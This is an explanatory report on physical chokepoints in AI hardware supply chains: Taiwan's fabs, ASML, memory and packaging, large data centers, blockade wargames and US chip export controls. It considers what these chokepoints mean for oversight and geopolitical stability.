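# Physical Chokepoints in AI Infrastructure and What They Mean for Oversight and Geopolitical Stability

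## What the chokepoints are and who holds them

Physical chokepoints in AI infrastructure are the factories, machines, data centers, power connections and cables that many AI developers depend on and that nobody can replace quickly. They interest governments and researchers because an industry that depends on a few sites should be easier to monitor, and if necessary to halt, than one spread over thousands. It is also easier to disrupt, by accident or by attack. Chokepoints matter mainly for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the projects that build them, because these need the most hardware.

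### From chip design to the user

A frontier model first needs AI chips, which are processors designed for training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI computing capacity exists and who owns it, tracks five large suppliers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The four American companies own no chip factories (fabs) and send their most advanced designs mainly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026), South Korea's Samsung is the only other contract manufacturer of comparable scale. Both companies print the finest layers of their chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

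The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and plants in Taiwan do this for nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Further back in the chain, China holds the strong position in mining and refining, with nearly 90 percent of the world's rare-earth processing by Heyes's figures.

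Finished chips go into servers, which are installed in data centers. This stage is less concentrated than the earlier ones, with a hundred or more large sites. Each site needs its own supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group recognizes these sites from the air, lists a substation and rows of backup generators among their usual features. Each site also needs a link to a main fiber-optic route. Users on another continent reach a model hosted there through one of several hundred subsea cables, many of which follow the same few corridors.

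Across the industry, the chain is therefore narrowest near its beginning and widens toward the user. A single data center can still depend on one power line, and a single country on two or three cables.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and compares it with 117 policy documents from governments and international bodies. It finds that the policies tend to name the visible end products, such as language models, and omit the materials, packaging and networking hardware that make those products usable.

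### When a chokepoint gives leverage

A chokepoint here means a place, firm or facility that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, adds that disruption there must be able to spread well beyond the site or sector. A general shortage of skilled workers can slow an industry down, but it is not a chokepoint because no single place, firm or facility would block the rest by failing.

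A single point of failure is a component whose loss, by accident or attack, stops the whole system. Some chokepoints fit this definition, but not all do. A data center's only substation is a single point of failure for that data center, though its loss would barely affect the wider industry. ASML is a chokepoint for the whole industry, yet if its factory closed tomorrow, the machines already in place would keep printing chips, at least while spare parts lasted. The damage would build up over years as fabs failed to expand.

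Leverage is the ability to change another party's behavior by granting access to something it needs, denying that access, or threatening to deny it. A chokepoint gives its holder leverage only if three conditions hold. The other party must have few substitutes, or it will buy elsewhere. Replacement must be slow, because threatening a shortage that would end within a month has little effect. And the holder must be able to withstand the consequences of carrying out the threat, including lost sales and retaliation.

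The threat of retaliation may have influenced American chip policy. In December 2025 President Donald Trump reversed a ban on selling Nvidia's H200, then one of the most advanced AI chips, to China. Heyes reads the reversal as a sign of concern over Chinese retaliation, which is plausible but hard to separate from the chip companies' own wish to sell. China did have the means to retaliate. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5 percent of US chipmakers' equipment and materials and controls some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Even the 5 percent share can matter if it includes items nobody else sells.

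Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It also projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. So for now, substitutes are few and slow to arrive. This does not settle who would give way first in a dispute, because the side with more to lose may also be more willing to suffer.

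### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how such positions turn into state power. It argues that large networks tend to grow a few hubs that are far better connected than the rest, and that the resulting imbalances last. This contradicts a liberal view of globalization on which economic networks disperse power: if everyone depends on everyone else, a threat hurts the sender too, and any imbalance should shrink as new connections form. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from whatever passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, and can cut an adversary off from the flow, which it calls the chokepoint effect.

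Besides authority over the hub, the state needs domestic laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator to cooperate. Farrell and Newman compared two networks to show the difference this makes. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could force the operator to hand over information and to exclude other states, so long as they agreed among themselves. In internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over data but had no institutions for demanding that they cut off another country. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor gains a bargaining advantage from its position in a network.

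The theory fits AI hardware only in part. A bank needs the messaging system for every payment, so whoever controls the system can shut the bank out at any time. A chip passes through Taiwan only once, and after delivery it works for years wherever it is, unless the maker has built in a way to control it remotely. Denying a rival chips therefore limits its future growth in computing capacity much more than the capacity it already has.

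The panopticon effect applies better to AI infrastructure. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated, largely from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. As 何 explains, the method relies on almost all the advanced chips going through packaging in Taiwan. Because the chips are shipped from one island, a research group with no authority over anyone could produce the estimate.

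Jurisdiction is also harder to determine for hardware than for a payment system. Liu and Turobov distinguish where a firm is headquartered from where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Neither headquarters nor production alone gives a government control, and in practice cutting off supply may require the consent of several states.

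### Training, inference and model weights

What the holder of a chokepoint can stop depends on whether a model is still being trained or already in use. During training, a large cluster of chips processes data and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, usually over weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of the job in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The finished weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, but serving a billion users takes a great many.

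Stopping a training run mainly delays the developer. Developers save the partly trained weights at intervals, so a power cut destroys only the work done since the last save, and training can resume when the cluster recovers or another becomes available. If no comparable cluster exists, the delay could be long, but only the largest runs need the largest sites. With capacity equal to one million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a laboratory could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

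A finished model is much harder to stop, because someone has to reach every copy. An order to one company might be enough if that company keeps the weights secret, but there is nobody to order if the weights are free to download. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how the American lead in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread, which chip policy did not intend. Theft can have the same effect as free release, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists model weights among the assets that foreign intelligence services might try to steal from a data center.

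Training is also far less tied to location than inference, as Brookings notes. Inference benefits from being near its users because distance delays the answers, but developers can train models wherever power is cheap and permits are quick. So training is easier to interrupt than inference, but also easier to move to another country if developers have a few years to build there.

A building's size also doesn't reveal which work it does. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. The same chips can switch between these uses. Existing chips are also becoming less of a limit on deployment. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold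 in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Where the large data centers stand and who owns them

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is the most detailed public record of these sites, drawing on satellite images, building permits and company statements. It counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (generally within 10 kilometers), share a hardware owner or operator, and run chips specialized for AI. The latest release covers 99 sites, whose computing hardware has a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads raise the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with a peak demand of about 11 gigawatts for all of New York City.

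The five largest hold more than a quarter of that computing power. The table gives their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
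| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

All five are in the United States, and so are most of the rest. Texas alone has 15 of the 99 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Malaysia has some of the larger foreign sites. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

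The 99 sites hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. The search began with the United States and with large, recent buildings, so the American share of the list cannot be used to estimate the American share of world capacity. However, the customs data, which are a separate source of evidence, point to the same conclusion. Rankings go out of date within weeks. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

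Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all capacity sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* notes that about three quarters of Google's stock consists of chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

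The companies that own AI computing capacity are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the capacity they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A rule binding a few American cloud companies would therefore affect much of frontier AI development. It would also affect a great deal of other computing, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Who rents which data center, and how much of it, is often secret.

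A data center abroad also involves the host country's government. Brookings warns that host governments could gain leverage over American decisions, and that this would be hard to undo because data centers are so expensive to move. It compares this risk to dependence on Taiwan's fabs, though it thinks AI data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. A host government's promises also cannot protect a data center from a third country, as Iran showed in March 2026 when its drones struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf.

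### Four questions for every case

A lithography factory and a cable on the seabed have little in common, but the same four questions apply to both.

Concentration may make AI easier to observe, but an outsider without the owner's help would still have to learn that a facility exists, how large it is and what work it does. Satellite images are much more useful for the first two than for the third.

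Whether a chokepoint makes AI easier to stop depends on whether the goal is to stop a training run or a model already in use, and for how long.

To use a chokepoint in bargaining over AI, its holder must be able to restore access once the other side complies. The power to destroy the chokepoint is not enough. A government can restore access by granting an export license, but not after it has bombed the building.

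A dispute over a facility can also expose those who depend on it but have no part in the dispute, such as a bank that keeps its records in the same cloud, a town that shares the power line, or the country that agreed to host the building.

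## Chip factories in Taiwan and the few firms that supply them

Nearly all frontier AI chips pass through fabrication and packaging plants along Taiwan's west coast. *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips used in AI at over 90 percent. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so the supply of these chips depends on the two sides staying at peace.

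### How a fab makes an AI chip

Chipmaking begins when a wafer maker melts very pure silicon in a quartz crucible, pulls out a single large crystal, and slices it into discs 30 centimeters across, called wafers. The fab then builds circuits on each wafer one layer at a time. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive chemical, project the pattern for that layer onto it, wash away part of the chemical, and etch the film where the chemical is gone. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and more than a thousand steps, so a wafer spends about three months in the fab. Engineers name each generation of the process by a length, such as 3-nanometer. These names no longer describe any measurement, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

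ASML's machine produces extreme-ultraviolet light for a chip's finest layers by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser some 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn the idea into a machine that fabs could use, and ASML still delivers only a few dozen a year. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip.

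Samsung and Intel own the same machines, so the machines alone don't explain TSMC's position. Much of its advantage is in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, which a fab raises through years of small corrections. Customers also design each chip for one manufacturer's process and must redo much of the design to move to another. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production.

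High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different fabs, run by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix sold more than half of the world's supply in 2025. To make HBM, these companies thin their memory chips, stack eight or more and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. A single bad layer can spoil a stack, and the processor company has to test and approve each maker's product. Samsung has made memory for decades, yet it needed more than a year to get Nvidia's approval for one recent generation of HBM.

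Advanced packaging, the last step, puts the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's version, CoWoS, at a comparable scale or yield.

Koopmanschap and Barten, who study how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, see this concentration as an advantage. Inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the fab through packaging to a monitored data center, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed. They also argue that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) likewise considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and warns that a more dispersed industry would make tracking substantially harder.

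The technical case is convincing, but Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out politics and commerce. Inspectors in Taiwan would need the consent of its government, which most international bodies exclude. A halt would also stop most of the business of a company that took in $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Every chip already installed in a data center would keep running.

### TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan

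In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing its planned total there to $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for four or more additional fabs and packaging plants, but gave no dates and said the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, and the company planned to start 3-nanometer production at the second in the latter half of 2027. It is also adding a 3-nanometer fab in Japan. Its German fab will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry.

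Over the next several years, TSMC will also build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. In 2025, before the latest expansion, the company said Arizona would eventually hold about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer processes. Most of the rest would presumably stay in Taiwan.

This is probably due more to Taiwan's experienced engineers and specialized suppliers than to cost. TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later, which it can afford with a margin of 67.7 percent. Taiwan's government also wants the newest processes to be used in Taiwan before they go abroad.

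Until the American packaging plants open, most AI processors made in Arizona have to be shipped to Taiwan to be joined to their memory, most of which comes from South Korea. If Taiwan were cut off before then, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but few of them would become finished AI chips.

### Electricity, gas, helium and quartz

A fab runs day and night, and a short power failure can ruin the wafers in production. In 2018 an outage of about half an hour at Samsung's plant in Pyeongtaek destroyed wafers worth tens of millions of dollars. TSMC uses 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and CSIS expects that share to reach 15 percent around 2030.

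About half of that electricity comes from imported liquefied natural gas (LNG). Gas is harder to store than coal or oil, and Taiwan keeps only an 11-day reserve, which the government will raise to 14 days from 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). Qatar supplied 33.7 percent of Taiwan's LNG in 2025, slightly more than Australia. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) calculates that Qatari gas produced about 16 percent of the island's electricity.

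Fabs use helium mainly to carry heat away from the wafer. Other gases do this less well, and neon might cost 10,000 times as much, according to the physicist Moses Chan in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Producers extract helium from natural gas, so an attack on a gas plant can cut off both. Taiwan was vulnerable to such a cutoff because its chipmakers relied heavily on Qatar. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that they bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier.

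Ultrapure quartz affects fabs less directly. Wafer makers need it for their crucibles, and most of the world's supply comes from two companies that mine around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies in September 2024, but they resumed within weeks, before their customers ran short. A stoppage there would affect fabs only after the crucible and wafer makers had used up their stocks, whereas a power failure affects fabs immediately.

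### What the Iran war did to the fabs

The war that began at the end of February 2026 disrupted supplies of two of these inputs at once, helium and liquefied natural gas (LNG). Iranian strikes hit a Qatari gas facility and the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, which cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) estimated that the shutdown of Qatari exports also removed roughly 20 percent of the world's LNG.

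Taiwan had less time to react than its neighbors. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Japan's LNG stocks would last about three weeks and that South Korea has room for at least 52 days' supply. But Taiwan had a few more weeks of gas on ships already at sea, and its state importer, CPC, began buying replacements. A trader quoted by S&P Global put the need at about seven cargoes a month. Australia and the United States supplied some of them, and the energy minister of an unnamed "major" producer assured Taiwan of supply, according to Gas Processing News' *Taiwan says it has assurances over LNG supplies from 'major' country* (2026). The government also burned more coal. *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market* (Ong, 2026) reports an estimate of billions of dollars in additional spending on oil and gas. By May, Taiwan had secured enough gas to last through September and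 had suffered no electricity shortage.

The helium shortage followed a similar course. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in April that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect (AFP, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). That month China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own users. Hsiao (*China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026) saw the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last.

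Nobody has measured a loss of chip output from these disruptions. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the semiconductor industry's sales or production after ten weeks, and its figures cover the Korean memory makers as well as Taiwan. TSMC's revenue for April to June rose 12 percent from the previous quarter. Revenue can rise with prices, but the company also reported using more of its capacity, which a fab short of gas or power could not have done.

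There is less evidence for the autumn. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described a continuing global shortage affecting a range of industries. According to Marketplace, one of the three helium suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, was rationing its customers in November. The chemist Sophia Hayes told the program that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

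Fabs had no substitute for helium, but they could replace Qatar's supply with helium from other countries because ships could still reach Taiwan and South Korea and chipmakers could outbid most other buyers. A blockade of Taiwan would be much worse, since it would cut off every supplier at once.

### What a blockade would do

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports the most detailed public study of that possibility, a series of 26 CSIS wargames set in 2028. In each game, China declared a zone around Taiwan and ordered ships bound for the island to stop first at Chinese ports for inspection. The designers gave China four escalating levels of force: coast guard boardings, submarines and mines, open attacks on ships at sea, and a wider war. Taiwan and the United States also had four levels, the lowest of which confined Taiwan's forces to its own waters. In 21 games, the designers fixed both levels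 in advance to see what would happen if neither side changed course. In the other five, the players chose for themselves.

The games advanced week by week. The team used one set of models to estimate which merchant ships would be willing to sail, a second to estimate how many would get through, and a third to estimate how the arriving cargo would affect electricity, industry and daily life. Shipping experts unanimously told the team that commercial lines would obey Chinese notices. Most charters also contain a clause that ends insurance if the major powers fight one another. The team therefore assumed that ordinary traffic to Taiwan would stop and that governments would have to run their own ships from Japan.

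Energy was the weak point in every scenario.

| Fuel | Stock before the blockade | When it runs out without resupply |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 12 days | About 10 days |
| Coal | 45 days | 7 weeks |
| Oil | 146 days | 20 weeks |

The oil lasts longest but helps least, because power stations use only about 1 percent of it. According to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), if no ships arrived, electricity output would fall to 20 percent of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Larger stocks and other preparations would keep output at 80 percent in the eighth week.

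In a power shortage, fabs might keep running longer than most other electricity users. Oxford Economics notes that Taiwanese authorities have historically protected strategic industries at the expense of households and less valuable factories. But if electricity output fell to 20 percent of normal, TSMC's usual consumption would take nearly half of it, and the government could hardly allow that when it also had to power hospitals and water pumps. The fabs would probably close within two months, and perhaps much sooner if they ran out of imported chemicals first.

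The military results depended mainly on whether the United States intervened. Taiwan could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard alone, but when China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, China destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for the island. With American help, convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, but with very heavy losses. In one scenario, electricity fell to 35 percent of normal before it recovered, and Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

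The players had trouble keeping the fighting limited, although most seemed reluctant to escalate. The navies fired on each other in all five free-play games, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). Two of the five ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

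These results come from models, and Cancian does not estimate how likely a blockade is. The games also assumed that Taiwan would resist and, in most versions, that Japan would open its ports. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the research group Defense Priorities who spoke at the launch, doubted that other countries would join a coalition so readily. The fuel figures depend much less on such assumptions, because they follow from the size of Taiwan's stocks and how fast it burns them.

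China could also choose a milder measure. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said Beijing could call its action a quarantine, which, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. It might present this as enforcing its own laws on making or exporting chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, simulated an energy quarantine in Taipei in the summer of 2025 and repeated the exercise with European officials and on Capitol Hill (FDD, *Power Under Pressure*, 2025). According to Fox News, FDD concluded that a quarantine could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks and force its leaders to choose between hospitals and chipmakers. In December 2025, China's armed forces practiced closing Taiwan's main ports in a large drill.

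As a bargaining tool, a quarantine has an advantage over bombing the fabs, because China could lift it once it got what it wanted. It could also apply it selectively. Several trade experts told the CSIS team that China might let its own trade with Taiwan continue, since Chinese factories turn Taiwanese chips into products worth far more. Beijing could then go on receiving chips while it held up everybody else's. (China could try to cut Taiwan's subsea cables at the same time, a separate weakness.)

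Data centers elsewhere would keep running but stop growing. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated, a year without new chips would leave the world with less than 40 percent of the capacity it would otherwise have had. Developers with the largest stocks of chips, most of them American, would suffer least at first. The shortage would hit much sooner for car and phone makers that need Taiwanese chips every month.

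### Does the "silicon shield" protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name, and Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The phrase covers two claims. One is that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips. The other is that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too, even though no treaty obliges it to.

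Trade gives the first claim some support, as the experts' advice to CSIS suggests. But Beijing sees unification as a matter of sovereignty, and it has accepted economic losses for such aims before. Its stake in the fabs is also shrinking, at least in AI, because American export controls already deny it TSMC's best AI chips and it is building its own chip industry. Any restraint that chips place on China is therefore probably weakening each year.

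Dependence on Taiwan's chips might even invite an attack. Seizing the fabs would gain China little, because they can't run for long without parts, software and technicians from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power, they might try to stop the fabs from running, accepting the loss of Taiwan's chips because the United States would lose more. The blockade games suggest one reason for caution, since the attempt would carry a serious risk of war with the United States and China would lose many ships and aircraft.

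The second claim depends on decisions in Washington. The United States has reacted to its dependence on Taiwan in two opposite ways, by treating the island's defense as a vital interest and by trying to escape the dependence. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips that Americans need. Lutnick argued that the United States could protect Taiwan better if it had its own supply, since it could not count on shipments from the island during a war. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that Taiwan would not agree to the split.

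In late 2021 the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris took the idea of a shield further in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal. They argued that American threats to fight for Taiwan were losing credibility and that making the island not worth taking might deter China. They proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, possibly through an automatic mechanism, so that Beijing could not hope for last-minute hesitation.

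Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of blowing up the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that this was unnecessary because the fabs would be useless to China without foreign equipment and materials. When an American congressman mentioned the idea in 2023, defense minister Chiu Kuo-cheng answered that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities.

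The proposal has two further problems. If China wants Taiwan for reasons other than chips, losing the chips may not deter it. The threat is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would require the Taiwanese to ruin their own economy when they might still hope to save something from the war. An automatic mechanism would solve the second problem but create a worse one, since a false alarm could then destroy the world's supply of advanced chips.

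A less violent version may already exist. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely if China invaded, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said in 2022 that an invasion would make the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Disabling the machines is easier to threaten than bombing them because the owner may be able to switch them on again. The threat also removes one motive for invasion, the hope of capturing a working industry. It would not deter China from invading to deprive the United States of chips, since disabling the machines would serve that aim.

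China did not invade Taiwan before TSMC existed and has not invaded since, so the historical record can't settle the dispute. Swift complained at the CSIS launch that governments often credit their own strategy when an attack doesn't happen, without investigating why it didn't. That criticism also applies to the silicon shield theory.

### Whether moving production abroad makes war less likely

New fabs in Arizona and Japan would reduce the damage from a war over Taiwan. Their effect on the risk of such a war is harder to judge, because it depends on which version of the silicon shield theory is true.

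If China holds back because it needs Taiwanese chips, moving some production to Arizona changes little, because China would still lose the output of the fabs in Taiwan and the United States would hardly sell it replacements during a war. If China might attack to cripple American AI, fabs outside Taiwan make war less likely, because an attack would achieve less. But if the United States would defend Taiwan mainly for its chips, relocation weakens a deterrent against China, and the Taiwanese who oppose relocation have good reason to worry.

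American interest in Taiwan is older than TSMC, however, and rests partly on the island's position between Japan and the Philippines and on what other allies would conclude if the United States abandoned it. A few fabs in Arizona are therefore unlikely to determine whether the United States defends Taiwan. Relocation seems more likely to lower the stakes for everyone modestly and slowly.

The years of construction could themselves be dangerous. If Beijing expected American dependence on Taiwan to fall sharply by the mid-2030s, it could see a reason to wait until the United States was less willing to fight, or a reason to act before it lost the chance to do serious damage. No public evidence shows which argument Chinese leaders find more persuasive. Neither is likely to become urgent soon, because 13 more plants are being built in Taiwan.

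Moving some chip production from Taiwan to Arizona would give inspectors hardly any new firms to deal with, because the Arizona fabs also belong to TSMC, use the same ASML machines and need memory from the same three suppliers. Inspectors would, however, have more sites to visit and need permission from more governments. The United States would gain direct legal authority over that production, which it now influences mainly through its control of the designs and equipment that TSMC uses.

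## Export controls on AI chips and the attempt to track where chips go

The United States makes few advanced AI chips, but it can still forbid their sale to China. American companies design most of them, and the fabs that make them use American software and machinery. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law also covers goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology. A processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Singapore may therefore need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Farrell and Newman considered legal authority over a hub necessary for cutting off an adversary, and the rule gives Washington that authority.

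### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require a license for selling China any chip that exceeded two thresholds, and it normally refused the license. The first threshold was 4,800 for processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because a training run spreads over thousands of them. BIS also restricted American equipment and services for China's advanced fabs. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

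Because a chip had to exceed both thresholds, Nvidia could sell China the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the threshold for link speed. The H100 and H800 both perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800, so both now needed a license. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running finished models, and a limit on processing power did little to stop Chinese companies from using it that way. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needed for its own processors.

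Policy has changed repeatedly since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May, days before companies had to comply. It also stopped sales of the H20 in April, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. After President Trump decided to permit sales of the H200, BIS set terms in January 2026. It would consider applications case by case, require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and limit China to half as much as American customers received. By then Beijing was more reluctant than Washington to let the sales proceed. It had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and it held up the H200 until late January, when it let three of China's largest technology companies buy the chip, according to a Reuters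 report cited by the Washington Examiner.

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country without importing any. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of Chinese developers doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). BIS (2026) had announced a rule against this practice in November, effective November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule regulates rental by requiring a license for advanced chips used in a data center that provides "significant" computing power to firms with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

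The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final customer has its headquarters in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion in those five countries higher than normal. One American reseller with an office in Malaysia said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, but that the company would accept this if it got chips to the right people (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

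The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of, making it harder to evade a ban by setting up a subsidiary. Washington suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

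### What the controls have done to China's supply

China's small share of AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's estimates is consistent with the controls having worked but doesn't prove that they did. American cloud companies have spent far more on data centers than Chinese ones and would probably have led even without the controls. But Chinese developers do name chips as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

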